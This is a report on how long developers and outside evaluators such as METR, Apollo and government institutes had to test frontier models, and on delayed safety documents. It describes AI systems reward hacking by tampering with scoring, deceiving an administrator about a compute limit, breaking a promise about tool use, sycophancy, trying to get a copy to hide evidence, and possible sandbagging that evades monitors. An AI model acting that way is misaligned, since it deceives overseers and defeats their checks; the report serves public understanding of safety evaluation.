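Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within days of the launch. He wrote on X that the company's safety culture and procedures had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark quoted by the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024). As a senior manager, he knew the company's priorities well, but his criticism is general and does not mention GPT-4o's tests or the time allowed for them. His team, which worked on controlling future systems smarter than people, did not run those tests. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which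 is some reason for caution about his criticism.

On 4 June thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom signed anonymously, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", but did not mention testing time. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from warning the public. They asked the companies for four commitments: no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, an anonymous channel for raising concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who go public when other channels have failed.

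Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, went a little further in a New York Times interview. He said OpenAI had safety procedures, but they rarely seemed to slow anything down, and gave the Bing test in India in 2022 as an example. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the Times article.

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. In a podcast interview that the Post quoted in July, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. His claim is about testing time, but he left three months before GPT-4o's launch, so it cannot be first-hand evidence about that launch.

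He then testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had also "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". The spoken phrase was "speed of deployment over rigor" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). He did not name a model, give dates or say how many days testing took. He said that the incentives to move fast apply to the entire industry, and that developers who test without rigor might miss a dangerous ability.

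Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified at the same hearing. In her paraphrase of the companies' position, they ask the public to trust them while "profit incentives and unrelenting market pressure" drive their decisions. She did not apply this to any particular launch.

Saunders gave no example at the hearing of what he meant by "repeatedly", and he was not cross-examined on it. His testimony makes it more likely that the week in May was part of a pattern, but the only accounts of what happened that week still come from the anonymous sources and the company's own representative.

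### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its release, and by early May 2025 it reported having made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The update it rolled out on 24 and 25 April made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

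The fault arose in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model writes answers and scoring signals reward the better ones. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

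OpenAI listed the checks that it runs on such an update:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. These generally looked good.
- Hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known inside the company as "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their main worry was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
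- Safety evaluations, which mostly concern harm by a malicious user and also cover questions about suicide and health.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI reserved its framework tests and red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. It had tests for deception and hallucination, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI researchers were studying how models mirror users and how users become dependent on them, but this work had not become part of the release checks. In its August 2024 system card, the company had already reported that early testers had used words such as "This is our last day together" to the model,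 and said this needed further investigation.

Managers therefore had to choose between good scores and the unease of some testers. They launched because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the company knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to treat problems such as deception or personality as reasons to stop a launch even without firm numbers.

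The April 2025 update was an alignment failure in the plain sense of the term. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". There is no sign that the model hid anything from its testers. The testers noticed something, but managers gave it too little weight, much as Google's managers had done with the concerns of Bard's reviewers.

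It is much harder to see what part competition played in the April 2025 update. OpenAI did not name a rival or mention a deadline in either of its explanations. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, so there was no launch event to hold before a competitor's. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part, but staff told reporters about the long days and the refused request before the 2024 launch, and no similar accounts of this update have come out.

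Competition may have given OpenAI a reason to train the model on user ratings, since a company fighting for users wants to please them. But OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and a company with that many users would want to please them even without a close rival. More testing time might also have changed little. The automated tests would have given the same good scores a month later, and the trial users would probably have liked the model just as much. The testers with doubts might have worked out what bothered them, but OpenAI already had enough warning to delay the release and decided not to.

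About a week before the update, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had downgraded persuasion in its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Despite the suspicious timing, the change is unlikely to have let the update through, because OpenAI did not apply the framework's tests to routine updates of this kind.

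### The Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The Raines filed in San Francisco County Superior Court and also named Altman and unidentified employees and investors, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, isolated their son and encouraged him. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would examine whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT "to try to win the AI race".

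The parents' claims about testing are more precise than anything in the press. According to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*, they allege that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for late 2024, but that Altman moved the release to 13 May after learning that Google would unveil a new version of Gemini on 14 May. They say this left seven days for safety tests. If the parents can prove this, it will establish the original release date, which the reporting lacks, and show that the launch was brought forward by months rather than days. So far, no public document confirms the allegation.

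Later suits against OpenAI add little independent support. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another plaintiff alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week. The same passage quotes the remark about the launch party from the Post's 2024 article. According to Kahn and colleagues, Murati told the testers that the date could not move, although Altman may have set the date.

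OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company later called Adam's use of ChatGPT unauthorised, because its terms bar under-18s and conversations about suicide or self-harm, and argued that those terms limit its liability. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Edelson replied that the company had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing. The case appears not to have reached trial, and no court seems to have ruled on the claims about testing.

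Even if the launch was rushed, Adam Raine's parents would still have to show that the rush contributed to his death. The tests that staff squeezed into that week covered weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, and would not have shown how GPT-4o answers a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. Red-teamers did cover self-harm, and they had started in March. The sycophantic update cannot have contributed, because Raine died on 11 April 2025 and OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April.

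## o3 in April 2025, and how long outside testers have had since 2023

After the hurried launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing. But on 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that its testers were getting less time. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its newest models, and that the tests had become less thorough. Investing.com summarised the story in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and a smaller relative, o4-mini.

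### What the newspaper's sources said

Some of o3's testers had less than a week. The Financial Times compared this with the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) described a fall from months to days. That overstates the decline, because GPT-4's six months included more than testing. The testers still thought they had too little time. One said it was a time for more caution and called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

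The sources explained that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Investing.com also mentioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek as background. This is evidence of a general hurry, but it does not identify a rival launch that OpenAI was trying to beat or an earlier schedule for o3 that managers had shortened. Investors were probably not the cause this time, because OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round earlier that month.

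The most specific complaint concerned tests of how much a model could help someone make biological weapons. For such a test, a developer can collect a special set of biology data, train the model further on it (known as fine-tuning) and ask experts to judge the result. OpenAI had committed to these tests but, according to the Financial Times, had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning, so outsiders could not tell how o1 or o3-mini would have done with the same extra training.

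A former technical employee also said OpenAI was testing earlier checkpoints and then releasing a model that had changed since, and called this bad practice.

Eight people is a good number of sources for such a story, and their account of the time allowed is probably right. It is less certain that they could see the whole testing plan. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that staff could not easily tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. Someone who had five days with o3 may not have known what another team had done with an earlier checkpoint.

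### How well OpenAI's defence holds up

Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said it had become more efficient by automating tests, and that the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It added that no common standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the company's Preparedness Framework, published that week.

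Automation can make up for a short testing period on some tests. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes running sets of forbidden requests through the models and having another program grade the replies. The models scored near 1 in most categories, much as o1 did. A tester would learn little more from such tests in six months than in six days.

Automation helps less when somebody has to interpret the results. In METR's evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor read 385 test runs for signs of cheating and flagged 27. Staff read those and judged that 14 were real cheating. The same monitor had caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. It spared people from reading more than 350 transcripts, but nearly half of its alarms were false, and staff had to read the flagged runs to find out which. The biology tests that the Financial Times's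 sources said were missing depend even more on human work.

The claim about checkpoints is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote in the system card that outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates, which partly answers the objection. But no comparison of the versions has been published, so readers must take "nearly identical" on trust. Small changes in post-training can matter a good deal, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed later that month. In November 2025, OpenAI told METR that the checkpoint it had just declared final might contain a bug and that METR should ideally rerun its tests.

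The reply on fine-tuning is correct that no agreed standard required it, but there is a better defence. Only OpenAI holds the files that make up o3, so a criminal could retrain the model only by stealing them or by using a service that OpenAI chose to offer. The missing tests are therefore less urgent than they would be for a model that anyone can download. They would still be useful, because extra training is also a way to elicit a model's capabilities.

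Heidecke and the tester who used the word "reckless" were both giving opinions about the balance between speed and thoroughness, and neither side published the testing plan that could settle the matter.

### What METR and Apollo found in o3

On the day of o3's release, METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a task. It expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would produce higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* brought the remark to wide attention, and many readers took it as confirmation of the Financial Times story.

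TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. All Global News' copy of the article, *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, includes the correction. OpenAI said METR worked for 15 days on earlier checkpoints of both models. That is shorter than the month METR once estimated proper elicitation would take, but more than twice the week or less that some of the newspaper's sources described. Both accounts can be true because OpenAI gave different groups different amounts of time.

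METR was right to warn that simple scaffolds might make the score too low, but a better scaffold does not always help. In METR's November 2025 tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do considerably worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's usual one.

The 15 days were long enough for METR to catch o3 cheating. In roughly 1% of all attempts, METR found that o3 tried "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was much higher on some tasks. When asked to make a computation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by overwriting the calls to the timer so that they recorded an implausibly short time. Counting successful cheating as failure, METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, half the time.

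Apollo Research tested the same models for scheming by giving them a goal and strongly nudging them to pursue it. In one test, a model had 100 computing credits for a training job that needed more, and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator asked about the figure, the model falsely said it had stayed within the original limit. In another test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in return for administrator rights, and then used it. Apollo found less scheming than in o1 and thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm through scheming, but it warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading its user about a mistake in its code.

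These are alignment failures, and the testers found them before the launch. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers that summer, that models that cheat in this way know users do not want it and do it anyway. OpenAI described the results in its system card and released o3. METR did not think the results pointed to a significant risk of catastrophe.

More days of testing might have produced a better estimate of how often o3 cheats, but would have helped less with METR's larger worry, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately hides its full ability. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's output but cautioned that the signs might not appear there. Detecting it would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning, which METR does not seem to have seen at the time.

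### Access, model by model

METR is the most useful source for comparing outside access over time. METR's dated list begins with a joint report on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and marks the evaluations it carried out in partnership with the developer. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The table below combines its accounts with those of the developers and the government institutes. A dash means that no figure is established. Years are release years, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is listed by the year of METR's report.

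| Model | Outside tester | Access before release | Version | Reasoning traces visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Alignment Research Center, whose team became METR | — | — | Not a reasoning model |
| GPT-4o (2024) | METR and Apollo Research | None: tested after release of the text version | — | Not a reasoning model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | UK institute | Yes, length — | — | Not a reasoning model |
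| o1-preview (2024) | METR | — | — | — |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint | Not a reasoning model |
| o3 and o4-mini (2025) | METR | 15 days of work | Earlier checkpoints | Apparently not |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks | — | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Yes, for some runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | — | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Yes |
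| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK institute | Yes, length — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | — | — |

Among the OpenAI models with a known figure, METR had no time before the release of GPT-4o, one week for GPT-4.5, 15 days for o3, and then four weeks and two weeks for later models. METR said its access to GPT-4.5 came a week before release. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 15 days for o3 are the time METR worked and the others are periods of access. Even so, they do not show a steady fall from months to days. The decline that the Financial Times described concerned all of OpenAI's testing, including the work of its own staff, for which no comparable series exists.

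METR also does not attribute the length of any testing window to pressure from a rival. The shortest window was for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the longest, four times as long, was for GPT-5 six months later. OpenAI's competitors were active throughout that year, so competition alone does not easily explain why GPT-5, a far more important release, had more time.

### What a two-week window contains

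The number of days can leave out a lot, as METR's published log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. On 5 November it got a version whose reasoning it could read, and sent OpenAI questions about how the model had been trained. A new checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, confirmed on 11 November that the second checkpoint was the final one, and reported the possible bug on 12 November. METR collected its main results after that and sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November. It published the finished report on 19 November.

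METR had the model it finally reported on for about one of the two weeks, and for only two days before the first draft went to the developer. METR still did several extra checks. It removed seven faulty tasks, which raised its estimate of the length of task the model could handle from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. It also read 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sandbagging. It could not finish a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds, which it attributed to infrastructure rather than a lack of time.

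The same two weeks of testing also reveal less as models improve. METR's method depends on finding tasks that a model fails, and there are few long tasks to choose from. In June 2026, METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In some tasks, the model submitted work containing exploits that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

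METR could treat these runs in three ways, and the results differ enormously:

- If cheating counts as failure, as usual, the model can complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours.

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors. A longer testing period would have left METR with the same tasks and the same cheating. It needed harder tasks that are difficult to cheat on, and those take months to build.

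By September 2026 METR had changed its method for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) used five demanding tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It aimed to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5, half of what OpenAI gave it for GPT-5. Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after its chief executive publicly called for slowing the pace of frontier AI, as the company noted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Either Anthropic thought ten days was enough for a narrow question, or it was in more of a hurry than its statements suggest. The length of the window alone is not enough to tell which.

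### More than a login

Outside testers got deeper access to models after the middle of 2025, which matters at least as much as the number of days they had. With GPT-5, METR could run automated checks on the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and METR found many cases of cheating that way. OpenAI also answered METR's first "assurance checklist". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the answers covered matters that outsiders cannot test by using the model. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work. METR said it had assumed these answers were true and had not independently verified them.

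In 2026 METR's work moved partly away from launches. Its reviews with developers that year included a critique of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, an attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and an assessment of how much automation was speeding up Anthropic's research. For the last of these, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. The conclusions rest substantially on evidence the public cannot see.

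When a review is not tied to a launch, a rival's announcement cannot directly shorten it, but the review also cannot stop the release of a particular model unless the developer chooses to wait for it.

### The government institutes

The United States and Britain each set up a government institute to test advanced AI in 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to new models before and after release. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and that the two institutes shared the results.

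The American institute tested o3's cyber and biological abilities. The British institute tested its cyber, chemical and biological abilities, its autonomy, and an early version of its safeguards. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of days either institute had for testing. Most of these subjects are forms of misuse, and autonomy is the closest to loss of control.

The British institute lost access for a different reason in September 2026. It did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

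Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their next models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, until American authorities had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but had received no confirmation when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the British tests of Astra must have followed American ones.

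Whatever the exact arrangement, the reported cause is a government's wish to see models first, not commercial competition. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. There were fewer testers in September 2026 than a year before, but it would be wrong to attribute the drop to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the evaluators may publish, and what they cannot test

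METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol repeats a warning from its November 2025 report that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based on public access. It gave the warning because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

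Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 5.5 was similar. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version for the system card. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described an imbalance of power with the companies and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator that complains loudly about a short testing window depends on the same company for its next one. That dependence is a reason to take METR's mild remark about o3 more seriously than its wording suggests, and not to read much into the absence of such remarks elsewhere.

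METR's other caveat is that it did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max or Claude Opus 5.5, and its work on GPT-5.6 Sol concentrated on ability. METR reasoned that current models are limited more by their abilities than by their goals, so measuring ability is more informative about catastrophic risk for now. When it reviewed GPT-5, METR had also considered whether models might sabotage their own developer, but it left most of that question out three months later because a convincing answer might require much deeper cooperation with the company than it had.

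The report on GPT-5.6 Sol explains why a longer window would not close this gap. OpenAI told METR that the model had misbehaved inside the company, including by trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring because the misconduct was fairly open and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, so the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that the model behaved well or that it hid its misconduct. To tell which, an assessor would need to know what the training had rewarded and what the model did when the company used it internally. METR called this impossible to validate in ordinary testing before release.

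Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the settings where testers obtained them. Anthropic bases its claims about Opus 5.5's alignment mainly on its own automated audit, which runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the audit still has limits.

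The assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 are meant to supply the missing access. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The publication terms are also better than METR's were in June. According to an Apollo statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo still cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to do so. Apollo's four-month assessment runs into 2027.

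## Late and missing safety documents: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Outside evaluators test only some models, so the public mostly depends on the developer's own system card. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI all released important models without one, and they never published some of the missing cards. Critics concluded that companies were rushing models out to beat each other, but a missing card is direct evidence only that the developer didn't publish one. The developer may have done the testing without writing it up.

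### What the companies had promised

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, voluntarily committed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in the model's performance, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A company could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish.

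The promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left the companies to judge which of their releases counted. It also set no deadline, so a company could publish its report three months after a launch and still claim to have kept its word. The White House created no way to check compliance.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge, and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit",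 but should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in their risk assessments.

The Seoul text is weaker than the White House text on test results. Its signatories affirmed that they would report a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but the Seoul text, unlike the White House one, does not list what a report must contain. It also sets no deadline for reports on individual models.

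### Four releases in 2025

| Model | Public access | First safety document | Lag | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | Tests done before launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | — | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | None given |

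All three lags are shorter than the 87 days users waited for the GPT-4o card in 2024.

Deep Research is a tool that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan and published the system card when it extended access to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI rated the model medium risk in all four areas of its safety framework and wrote that it had completed its safety testing before the first subscribers got access.

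OpenAI's Deep Research is the case with the clearest sign that a rival influenced timing. On 27 January 2025, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was alarming American investors, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released Deep Research six days later. Altman did not name the product, and OpenAI has not published an earlier schedule for it, so it is unclear whether it was one of the releases he meant.

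Google's case drew more criticism because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a stronger candidate for the best model in the world. At launch it led Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and it beat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on seven of twelve benchmarks, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House commitments almost certainly applied to it. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reported that OpenAI drew attention away from Google's launch by releasing a new image mode for ChatGPT at the same time, and that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

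On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming", but did not say whether the British or American government institute had examined it. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google delayed the documents because it publishes technical reports only on models that it considers to have left the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* supports this, because it lists no card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro and a footnote explains that Google released that model only as an experiment. The policy makes it less likely that Google left out the card that March because it was in a hurry, but it is a poor excuse. The White House promise applied to significant public releases, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model.

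Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, had six pages. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the model family became generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager", while Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". A longer report followed in late June, about three months after users got access to the model. Google's eventual documentation covers at least one test related to alignment, which assessed whether the model could work out how to deceive or undermine the people overseeing it. According to the AI Agent Index, Google concluded that the model had not reached either of its warning levels for this ability.

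In late August about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. According to Fortune (2025), Google replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This only partly answered the question Google had avoided in April, because the company did not say whether the British institute had finished testing before 25 March.

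OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro and two days before its own o3. A spokesperson said there would be no card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). This was reasonable under the White House wording, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own reasoning models were already stronger overall. But risk also depends on how many people use a model. An outside tester told CyberScoop that many companies would probably switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI kept comparing it with GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses. His firm needed four to five hours to write instructions that kept the new model within safe limits, and he expected less specialised customers to reuse their old instructions.

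### What a missing card is evidence of

Two critics of Google pointed to competition. Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that companies which could not keep their own transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush to dominate the field". Sandra Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, said that the pressure to be first was more common than it used to be. Neither claimed to know Google's schedule or how many days its testers had.

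Writing a model card is separate work from running the tests. Staff have to collect results from several teams, decide what is too dangerous to publish, and get approval from the lawyers and the press office. A company that is short of time can postpone all of that without cutting any tests. It may also want to keep its methods and scores from rivals, in which case competition reduces what it publishes without affecting its testing.

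There was also a political explanation. Nolan and Kahn noted that the Trump administration had promised lighter regulation and rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI. The companies had made their pledges to the Biden White House, and by spring 2025 they had less to fear from breaking them.

A late safety document is better evidence of poor testing if it describes tests the company ran, or safeguards it added, only after the launch, or if users find faults within days that an ordinary test should have caught. None of these has come to light for Deep Research. Google has said that it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch, and nobody has produced evidence against that. The evidence of poor testing is stronger for Grok 4.

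### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The next day the software developer Simon Willison noted that it had no model card, the name that xAI and Google use for a system card (Willison (2025) was commenting on the company's recent "self-inflicted mistakes"). Days earlier an older version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but gave no results.

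Researchers at two rivals publicly condemned the release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified* quotes him as saying he had hesitated to post because "I work at a competitor", but that "it's not about competition". Both men gain if customers distrust Grok, and OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 without a card three months before. Neither had inside knowledge of xAI's tests, but their central factual claim, that xAI had not published a safety report, was easy to check and true.

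Users soon found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion on a political subject, sometimes searched for what Musk had said and then agreed with him. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier scandal and answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions and said it was monitoring for more problems. These are simple alignment faults, and a tester who spent an afternoon asking the model opinion questions would probably have noticed at least the first.

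xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, is seven pages long without its references. With safeguards removed, the model answered 60% of questions correctly on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, or 71% in the version on xAI's website, against 22.1% for human experts. xAI concluded that expert-level biology was the area of greatest concern. It described filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and a set of instructions telling the model to refuse requests with clear criminal intent. With these measures in place, it judged the overall risk to be low.

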